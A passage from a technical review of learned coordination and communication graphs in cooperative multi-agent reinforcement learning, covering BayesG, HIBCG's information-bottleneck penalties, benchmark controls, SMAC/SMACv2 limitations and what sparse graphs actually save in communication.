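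$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \lambda) = q \ln\frac{q}{\lambda} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\lambda}.$$

With a prior of 0.2, the penalty is zero for a light that listens 20% of the time and 1.15 for one that listens 90% of the time. A light would therefore move from 20% to 90% only if this improved its policy objective by more than 1.15. With a prior of 0.5, the penalty is 0.37 for listening either 10% or 90% of the time, so it favours random masks over sparse ones.

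The Bayesian interpretation of BayesG is loose, because the method uses the policy loss, which is not a probability, in place of the probability of the data. In practice, BayesG trains a policy with a penalty on each link.

Duan and colleagues tested BayesG in the SUMO traffic simulator on a five-by-five grid, a 28-junction network from Monaco, and three networks from Manhattan with 33, 51 and 167 traffic lights. Each light's reward falls as more vehicles are halted at its junction. BayesG achieved higher rewards than six other methods on all five networks. Four exchange no messages, and the other two, CommNet and NeurComm, use messages from all neighbours. In a snapshot of the grid, lights outside a congested area were more likely to communicate with lights inside it.

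Duan and colleagues also compared learned masks with random masks and with no masks on the Monaco and 51-light networks. Learned masks did best, and random masks did much worse than no masks. The comparison with random masks, a control missing from the LTS-CG experiments, is good evidence that the choice of neighbours matters. It would be stronger if they had said whether the random masks removed as many links as the learned ones.

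Most of the sparsity comes from the road layout. In the largest network, a traffic light has 2.3 neighbours on average and at most four, so the layout excludes more than 97% of possible links before any learning. The masks also don't reduce the number of messages in the published procedure for running the trained lights, because every light sends its data to all its neighbours and each receiver applies its mask afterwards.

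### The information bottleneck

In May 2026, Duan and colleagues presented Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs (HIBCG), which start from GACG's graph and groups and add a penalty for information. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. It is based on *mutual information*, *I*(*X*;*Z*), the average number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *X*.

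Suppose a scout sees whether the enemy is on the left or the right, which is one bit, and which of four kinds of ground it is standing on, which is two more. All combinations are equally likely. Its teammate's best action *Y* depends only on the enemy's side. If *D* is what the scout sees and *Z* is what it passes on, the bottleneck minimizes

$$-I(Y;Z) + \beta\, I(D;Z).$$

The first term rewards useful information, and the second charges β for every bit passed on.

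| What the scout passes on | Useful bits | Total bits | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 3 | −1 + 3β |
| The enemy's side | 1 | 1 | −1 + β |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scout does best to pass on only the enemy's side if β is between 0 and 1. Above 1, the penalty for sending information exceeds its benefit, so the scout does best to send nothing.

HIBCG applies the same penalty to edges, based on how much an edge's weight reveals about the agents' observations. An edge that is always present adds no penalty, because its presence does not depend on what the agents observe. The bottleneck therefore limits how much the graph responds to observations rather than how many edges it has.

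Computing the mutual information exactly would require averaging over every situation the team might meet. Instead, the designer picks a fixed prior distribution for each edge's weight. The penalty is then the KL divergence between the distribution the team uses in the current situation and this prior. On average, this penalty is at least as large as the true mutual information.

### Cheap edges within groups

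HIBCG processes the edges and messages in five steps.

1. GACG supplies an initial graph and divides the agents into groups.
2. For each layer of the graph convolution, a network gives every edge a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the team draws a number from that Gaussian.
3. A gate turns the number into an edge weight. The gate can be a smooth function or a hard threshold.
4. After the last layer, another network compresses the information that each agent has received into a short message.
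5. Each agent chooses its action from its own observation, its last action and this message.

The prior for each edge is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. In most experiments, $\sigma_0$ was 0.1 for edges within a group and 0.01 for edges between groups. The penalty for one edge has a closed form, meaning that the team can calculate it directly without sampling:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

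Take an edge with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| | Prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.01 | ½(2 − 1 + 0) | 0.5 |
| Different groups | 0.0001 | ½(200 − 1 − 4.6) | 97.2 |

The penalty for the same edge is almost 200 times larger if it crosses between groups, so the edge has to improve the team's predictions far more to be worth keeping.

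The penalty pulls the numbers towards zero, but an edge can remain even when its number is zero. A sigmoid gate, for example, turns zero into a weight of 0.5, so a threshold has to remove the edge. Duan and colleagues set theirs to 0.6. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 roughly halved the graph's density with comparable win rates, so the number of edges depends heavily on a hand-chosen threshold.

The limit on messages comes from an earlier method, BVME, which Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They first shortened the messages in DICG and GACG from 30% to 5% of the length of an observation. Win rates fell with both methods, but more sharply with GACG's sparse graph. They attribute the sharper drop to each remaining edge having to carry more of the information the team needs. Comparisons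 with unlimited messages would not show this drawback of sparsity.

In BVME, each message is a random draw from a Gaussian with a learned mean and variance. A KL penalty of the same form as the one above increases as this Gaussian moves away from a prior that carries no information. With this penalty, agents performed as well as before or better, using 67% to 83% fewer numbers per message.

HIBCG applies the limit after the graph convolution, to the combined information that reaches an agent. This restricts what the agent uses in its decision, not what its neighbours send. The penalty also does not shorten the message, since a list of 17 numbers stays the same length even when most of them are noise. Saving bandwidth would require a shorter list or a coarser encoding.

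### A closer bound and a better policy

Duan and colleagues say that their grouped prior, which can give each block of edges its own variance, has a "no-regret" guarantee. A flat prior uses one variance for all edges, so it is a grouped prior whose block variances are equal. The best grouped prior therefore fits the edges at least as well as any flat one.

In the paper's example, ten agents form groups of four and six. The edge numbers have variances of 0.9 and 0.8 within the two groups and 0.3 between them. A flat prior with a variance of 0.6 overstates the information by 6.22 units. A grouped prior with the exact variances does not overstate it, and one with roughly the right variances, 0.7 within groups and 0.4 between them, overstates it by 1.36 units.

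The guarantee applies only to the best prior in the family. HIBCG uses fixed values that a person chose rather than searching for that prior. A poor choice can be much worse than a flat prior. With variances of 0.3 within groups and 0.85 between them, the error in the same example rises to 29.

A closer bound makes the penalty a more accurate measure of information, but it does not guarantee a better policy, because the proof does not cover the reward. On the map 3s5z, the grouped prior reduced the edge penalty by a factor of 4.3. Its win rate was 92.7%, compared with 90.8% for the flat prior, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Part of the reduction in the penalty also comes from the settings, since the flat prior used the strict value of 0.01 for every edge and the grouped prior relaxed it within groups.

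Another result is meant to show that ordinary Q-learning already preserves the useful information, so the team never has to estimate *I*(*Y*;*Z*). If *L* is the average squared error of the team's value estimates, the bound is

$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - h\!\left(\frac{L}{c}\right) - \frac{L}{c}\log(K-1), \qquad c = \frac{\Delta^2}{4K}.$$

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the best joint action, *h* is the uncertainty about whether the team picks it, and *K* is the number of joint actions. Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best joint action and any other. The bound is informative only if *L* is smaller than *c*.

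On 3s5z, where eight agents have 14 actions each, the number of joint actions *K* is about 1.5 billion. Duan and colleagues did not measure Δ, but if it is 1, the error would have to be below $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$. For 100 agents with 21 actions each, *K* is about $10^{132}$. Training does not reach errors that small, so the bound cannot explain how well HIBCG performed.

### Results with up to 100 agents

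The experiments covered four maps from SMAC, two from its successor SMACv2, and MAgent battles of 36, 64 and 100 agents. In SMACv2, the mix of units changes from battle to battle. The table shows win rates for SMAC and SMACv2 and returns for MAgent, averaged over the last tenth of training and at least five runs. CommFormer learns a communication graph, and ExpoComm uses a fixed one.

| Task | QMIX, no graph | GACG | CommFormer | ExpoComm | HIBCG, flat prior | HIBCG |
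|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 3s5z | 89.7% | 89.7% | 91.2% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 92.7% |
| SMAC, 1c3s5z | 91.4% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| SMAC, MMM2 | 38.6% | 48.8% | 77.4% | 20.4% | 54.2% | 81.4% |
| SMAC, 25m | 98.1% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 91.5% | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| SMACv2, protoss 8v8 | 32.8% | 35.8% | 36.3% | 43.3% | 35.5% | 44.8% |
| SMACv2, terran 10v10 | 42.0% | 37.5% | 45.9% | 51.1% | 39.4% | 50.9% |
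| MAgent, 36 agents | 2.19 | 1.63 | 2.50 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 2.74 |
| MAgent, 64 agents | 0.43 | −0.46 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| MAgent, 100 agents | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.52 | −0.98 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

HIBCG's clearest success is on MMM2, where the team has three types of unit with different roles. On 25m, where all 25 units are identical, the grouped prior made little difference and the team without a graph did slightly better. On the two SMACv2 maps, HIBCG and ExpoComm were within two percentage points of each other, although ExpoComm does not learn its edges.

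Limiting only the messages achieved most of HIBCG's improvement over GACG on MMM2, raising the win rate from 48.8% to 75.5%. Limiting only the edges raised it to 50.2%. Limiting both with a flat prior gave 54.2%, so a badly matched edge penalty cancelled most of the benefit of the message penalty. Using the grouped prior instead raised the win rate to 81.4%.

Reversing the prior, so that it penalized edges between groups less than edges within them, gave a win rate of 51.1%. This suggests that it matters which edges the prior favors. However, Duan and colleagues did not test a flat prior of 0.1 on this map, so some of the gain over the flat version may come from a looser prior rather than from the groups. The number of groups matters too. With two groups instead of three, the win rate was 65.9% and varied widely between runs.

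The MAgent results need more caution. Duan and colleagues report that HIBCG's lead over QMIX grows steadily with the number of agents, from 0.55 to 0.95 to 1.05. But the smallest team trained for three million steps and the other two for only two million. When all three had trained for three million steps, the leads were 0.54, 0.18 and 0.40. For the middle team, with 64 agents, the extra training lowered HIBCG's return from 1.38 to 1.05 and raised QMIX's from 0.43 to 0.87.

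HIBCG's messages had also stopped carrying information. On MAgent and SMACv2, the message network collapsed to its prior within 300,000 steps, and removing the messages from the trained teams left the results unchanged to two decimal places. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the agents' own observations, which were already detailed enough. The graph affects an agent's actions only through messages, so the edges cannot have helped these trained teams coordinate. HIBCG's lead must come from an effect on training or from chance.

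### Sparse graphs that still need every observation

On MAgent, HIBCG kept 13% to 14% of the edges at every team size, so agents in larger teams had more neighbours, about five in a team of 36 and 13 or 14 in a team of 100. In one battle with 64 agents, the groups followed the flanks of the battlefield, and most edges connected agents in the same group. The agents did not use this pattern when choosing their actions, although it looks sensible.

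With 64 agents, HIBCG's two KL penalties add 3.8% to the running time, not counting the time for the rest of the graph. GACG, which HIBCG builds on, already took 7.8 hours for a million training steps on a map with ten agents, about 15% longer than QMIX.

A soft gate saves no messages, because the sender has to transmit all its features even if the receiver then multiplies them by 0.01. A hard threshold could save messages if the agents knew in advance which edges it would remove. In HIBCG's standard mode, however, a central module collects every agent's observation at every step to compute the graph, so even agents that end up with no edges have to send their data.

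Duan and colleagues describe an alternative in which the team freezes one graph after training and agents exchange messages only along its edges, with no central module. This could save most of the communication, but the graph would no longer respond to what the agents observe. All the main results use the central module, so they do not show how well a team would perform with a frozen graph.

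## What the benchmarks can and cannot show (2019 to 2026)

HIBCG earned the highest returns on MAgent even though its agents did not use their graph when they acted. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right edges. A new method usually changes the number of edges, the choice of edges, the training loss and often the network, all at once. Four controls can separate the effects of these changes.

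- A random graph with the same number of edges shows whether it matters which edges the team keeps.
- The best fixed graph with that number of edges shows whether the edges need to change during a task.
- A complete graph with the same network and loss shows whether removing edges helps at all.
- The true dependency graph, where it is known, shows how much a perfect choice of edges could achieve.

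The table lists the main experiments that included each control or something close to it.

| Control | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Wang and colleagues, MACO | Learned edges did far better on Sensor, with smaller or no gains elsewhere |
| Random graph | Duan and colleagues, BayesG | Learned neighbours did much better |
| Fixed sparse graph | Yang and colleagues, MACO | Changing trees did much better than a line or star on Sensor |
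| Complete graph, same network | Wang and colleagues, MACO and StarCraft | Sparse graphs did far better on Sensor and learned faster in StarCraft |
| Complete graph, same network | Järnefelt and colleagues, MACO | Pruning helped on most tasks |
| Complete graph, same network | Duan and colleagues, LTS-CG | Sampled sparse graphs did better on two StarCraft maps |
| True dependency graph | Yang and colleagues, Aloha | The true graph did as well as changing trees, and better with an exhaustive search |

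The random graphs on MACO are the most informative control, because Wang and colleagues combined them with three training losses and compared them with three ways of scoring edges. On Sensor, learned edges averaged 19.7 to 21.0 over all of training, while random edges averaged 6.8 to 9.0. Learned edges also did better on Pursuit and Disperse, by smaller margins. On Aloha, the averages for random edges (36.0 to 39.1) fell inside the range for learned ones (29.7 to 44.8), and the ranges also overlapped on Hallway and Gather. So the choice of edges made a large difference on one of the six tasks, and on three it mattered no more than the choice of loss and scoring rule. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of edges in the random graphs with these results, so part of the difference could come from how many edges there were rather than which ones were chosen.

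Neither CASEC nor KINGS was compared with a fixed sparse graph or a graph of the true dependencies, although the true dependencies are easy to write down for some MACO tasks. In Aloha, ten islands stand in two rows of five. If only islands directly beside or opposite each other interfere, as in Castellini and colleagues' smaller version, 13 of the 45 pairs interfere. CASEC keeps nine edges, so it always leaves out at least four of these pairs. This may do no harm at steps when some islands have nothing to send, but comparing CASEC with a graph of all 13 edges would show whether the missing edges hurt performance.

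Yang and colleagues' line and star are also a limited control, since a better fixed tree may exist.

### Tuned graphs and few training runs

Most edge-pruning methods keep a fixed share of edges that someone must choose, as Wang and colleagues did for each task. Järnefelt and colleagues reused those shares for CASEC on MACO but searched for the best share for KINGS, among values at least as high as CASEC's. This gave KINGS a tuning advantage in their main comparison. When they compared the two methods at equal shares on four tasks, KINGS still did better in most cases.

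Tuning the share of edges in a sparse graph can by itself make it look better than a complete graph, which has no share to tune. Suppose five levels of sparsity have the same true win rate, individual training runs vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and each level gets five runs. The highest of the five averages is expected to be about five points above the true win rate, purely by chance. The complete graph lacks this advantage because it has only one average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the share on one set of runs and reporting results from new ones.

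The number of runs is also small. Wang and colleagues used eight, Järnefelt and colleagues used five, Gupta and colleagues used four for DMCG, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues used two. With the same standard deviation of ten points, a 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points on either side of the average for five runs and about seven for ten runs.

Most of the teams have fewer than 20 agents, which also limits the conclusions. A team of five has ten possible edges, while a team of 100 has 4,950, and finding the few that matter among thousands is a different problem. The experiments on larger teams provide little evidence about that problem, because HIBCG's agents did not use their graph and the road layout had already excluded most of BayesG's possible edges.

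### The same method with different scores

Results for the same method also differ between papers. On Hallway, CASEC succeeded almost every time in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but Gupta, Hare and Milzman reported a success rate of 5%. The complete graph's success rate changed much less, from about 100% to 98%, so the second paper alone would suggest that pruning makes Hallway almost impossible to learn. On Pursuit, CASEC caught 4.8 of the five prey in the first paper and 3.5 in the second. With the complete graph, the number fell only from 4.8 to 4.4.

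A baseline's score can also vary within one paper. On Sensor, Wang and colleagues' complete-graph baseline scored 0.0 with two of their losses and 7.4 with the third.

The problem extends beyond coordination graphs. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning and found widely different scores for QMIX on the same StarCraft maps. On the MMM2 map, game version and training length explained some of the variation, but scores still differed between papers that used the same version and training length. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, looked at 29 papers from the rest of 2022 and found that QMIX's scores had become consistent only on easy maps.

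The choice of maps can also change the ranking of methods. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC experiments, in which QMIX did better than VDN across 14 maps. On six of those maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster. Many papers on coordination graphs use six StarCraft maps or fewer, and several use two.

Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard procedure to make results comparable.

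1. Train each method ten times on every task, and test it on 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps.
2. Test the best policy from each run on another 320 episodes.
3. Rescale the scores so that tasks with different rewards can be combined.
4. Report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.
5. Calculate a 95% confidence interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from the runs on each task.

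The interquartile mean keeps one unusual run from dominating the result, but for sparse graphs it can hide failed runs. Suppose eight runs reach win rates of 0, 0, 90, 92, 94, 95, 96 and 98%. The ordinary mean is about 71%, while the interquartile mean is about 93% and does not reveal that a quarter of the runs failed. Böhmer and colleagues' hunters failed in this way on fixed sparse graphs. The procedure also calls for performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each score and would show such failures.

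### How much coordination StarCraft requires

Better statistics cannot help if a task doesn't need the ability that researchers want to measure. In *SMACv2*, Benjamin Ellis and colleagues tested whether SMAC has this problem. They trained *open-loop* teams, whose agents knew only their own identity and the time step, so they could follow a timetable of actions but not react to allies or enemies.

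On 3s5z, 1c3s5z and two other maps, open-loop teams trained with MAPPO won as often as teams with normal observations. Open-loop QMIX also did well on MMM2, although observations helped on some other maps. Only four maps were too hard for both kinds of open-loop team: 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. In a second test, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict a trained QMIX team's value estimates from the time step alone. For most of an episode, the error was only 5% to 10% of the average value.

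These results matter for methods that adapt their edges because a team whose units can all win by following a fixed schedule of actions doesn't need a graph that changes with the situation. Such a graph might still help the team learn faster. Järnefelt and colleagues tested KINGS on 1c3s5z, Duan and colleagues tested HIBCG on 3s5z, 1c3s5z and MMM2, and the CASEC paper used two maps, MMM2 and 5m_vs_6m. Of all these maps, only 5m_vs_6m clearly requires agents to react to what they see.

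SMACv2 makes three changes to prevent memorized timetables from working.

- The types of unit in each team are random.
- Starting positions are random. Either the two sides mirror each other or the enemy surrounds the team.
- Each type of unit has its own sight and attack range, close to those in the full game.

Open-loop teams failed on every SMACv2 map. SMACv2 also has an extended partial observability challenge, which hides each enemy from every agent except the first to see it. This gives agents a reason to share information, so the challenge is a better test of information graphs than ordinary SMAC.

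A scenario can require agents to react without requiring them to choose actions jointly. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) measured both requirements in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. One of their measures is the mutual information between two agents' actions at the same moment, given what both currently observe. If two units always attack the same target, chosen at random from two, the measure is one bit. If both attack the weaker enemy because both can see which one it is, the measure is zero, and the units don't need a payoff edge to agree.

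Tessera and colleagues trained agents with and without memory and took these measurements on the trained teams. The table covers two of their tests on SMAX, a re-creation of the StarCraft battles, and on the multi-agent particle environments (MPE), which include Speaker-Listener and Reference.

| Benchmark | Memory improves results | Actions linked at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
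| SMAX, SMACv2 maps | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All 37 scenarios | 16 | 24 |

On the SMACv2 maps, agents needed to remember what they had seen, but Tessera and colleagues found no sign that the agents matched their actions at the same moment. On two of the three maps, one agent's past actions did help predict another's later ones. SMACv2 therefore seems better suited to testing what agents know than to testing payoff edges.

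The measurements describe what the teams learned, not everything a task requires. All the teams learned with MAPPO or its independent version, IPPO, and neither method searches for a joint action. Hunters that had learned to leave their prey alone would show no link between their actions, even though hunting requires one. The tests also counted actions as linked whenever an estimate exceeded the average obtained after shuffling the actions, which could happen by chance about half the time if there were no real link. The finding of no link on the SMACv2 maps is therefore more convincing than the links found elsewhere.

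### Tasks that provably need cooperation

A stricter approach is to prove that a task cannot be solved without cooperation. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) note that nobody has established whether a given SMAC map requires cooperation. They use a grid world in which lasers kill any agent of a different colour. An agent of the same colour can block the beam by standing in it, which lets a teammate pass but earns no reward.

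A logical formula encodes each layout's rules for a limited number of steps. A solver first checks whether the team can win at all, then whether it can win without any agent blocking a laser for another. If the first check succeeds and the second fails, every win within that number of steps requires such blocking.

Five learning algorithms were trained on up to 500 layouts and tested on new ones. The whole team succeeded in up to 78.8% of attempts when teams could win without cooperating, but in at most 0.4% when they had to cooperate. Individual agents still reached the exit in up to 29.4% of cases when cooperation was required, so a reward that counts individual exits would overstate these teams' success.

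Molinghen and colleagues can also turn any winning run into a graph of who helped whom and when. Comparing this graph with a learned coordination graph would come close to providing the missing control for true dependencies. The two graphs wouldn't match exactly, because an agent may block a laser several steps before its teammate benefits.

Even on a suitable task, the total reward can fail to show how well a team coordinates. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) studied agents that divide up tasks on a map and waste a turn if two choose the same one. Among 121 pairs of methods with returns within 1% of each other, 31 differed at least twofold in how often agents chose the same task. When the researchers added a penalty for these conflicts, QMIX had 11.7% fewer of them, but its return changed by less than 0.4%. Two graphs with equal scores may therefore differ in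 how well they coordinate the agents, and counting collisions or failed joint attempts could reveal the difference.

### Three costs called communication

Sparse graphs are also meant to reduce communication, but papers use "communication" to mean messages during training, messages while the trained team acts, or computation. Wang and colleagues report saving 80% of communication on Aloha, but this is the percentage of edges removed and covers only max-sum messages.

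With ten agents, the complete graph has 45 edges, of which CASEC keeps nine. Each edge carries one message in each direction per round, so five rounds take 45 · 2 · 5 = 450 messages on the complete graph and 9 · 2 · 5 = 90 on CASEC's graph. Each message contains one number for each of the receiver's actions, so two numbers on Aloha.

The agents also have to share their histories. Suppose they do this by sending summaries of 64 numbers, the same length as in Deep Coordination Graphs. With CASEC, all 45 pairs exchange summaries before any pruning, so the agents send 90 summaries whether the final graph is sparse or complete. With a fixed sparse graph, they send only 18.

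| Graph | Summaries | Max-sum messages | All messages | Numbers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 45 edges | 90 | 450 | 540 | 6,660 |
| Nine edges chosen at every step | 90 | 90 | 180 | 5,940 |
| Nine fixed edges | 18 | 90 | 108 | 1,332 |

Choosing nine edges at every step cuts the number of messages by two thirds but the amount of data by only 11%, before counting the messages needed to agree on the edges. If the agents can broadcast their summaries by radio, ten broadcasts replace the 90 separate summaries, and the saving in data rises to 47%. If the nine edges form a tree, the agents can also replace the five rounds with 18 messages, one along each edge towards a chosen agent and one back, and still find the exact optimum.

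Pruning made CASEC's decisions slightly faster to compute in one set of timings and slower in another. During training in a simulator, one computer usually holds all the agents' data, so pruning saves no real messages. The table compares the main kinds of method.

| Kind of method | Messages in training | Messages when acting | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination sets (Zhang and Lesser) | Fewer | Fewer | Shorter max-sum, but each agent has to search for its set |
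| Payoff graphs that change at every step (CASEC, KINGS, SOP-CG) | No saving in a simulator | Fewer in max-sum, but all pairs still share histories | Little saved, and sometimes more needed |
| Fixed sparse payoff graphs | Fewer if agents learn outside a simulator | Fewer of every kind | Fewer payoffs and a shorter max-sum |
| Learned information graphs (LTS-CG, BayesG, HIBCG) | No saving in a simulator | Fewer only if senders know in advance which edges are missing | No payoff tables, but more than without a graph |
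| Graphs needed only in training (DICG in the critic) | No saving | None needed | No graph to compute after training |
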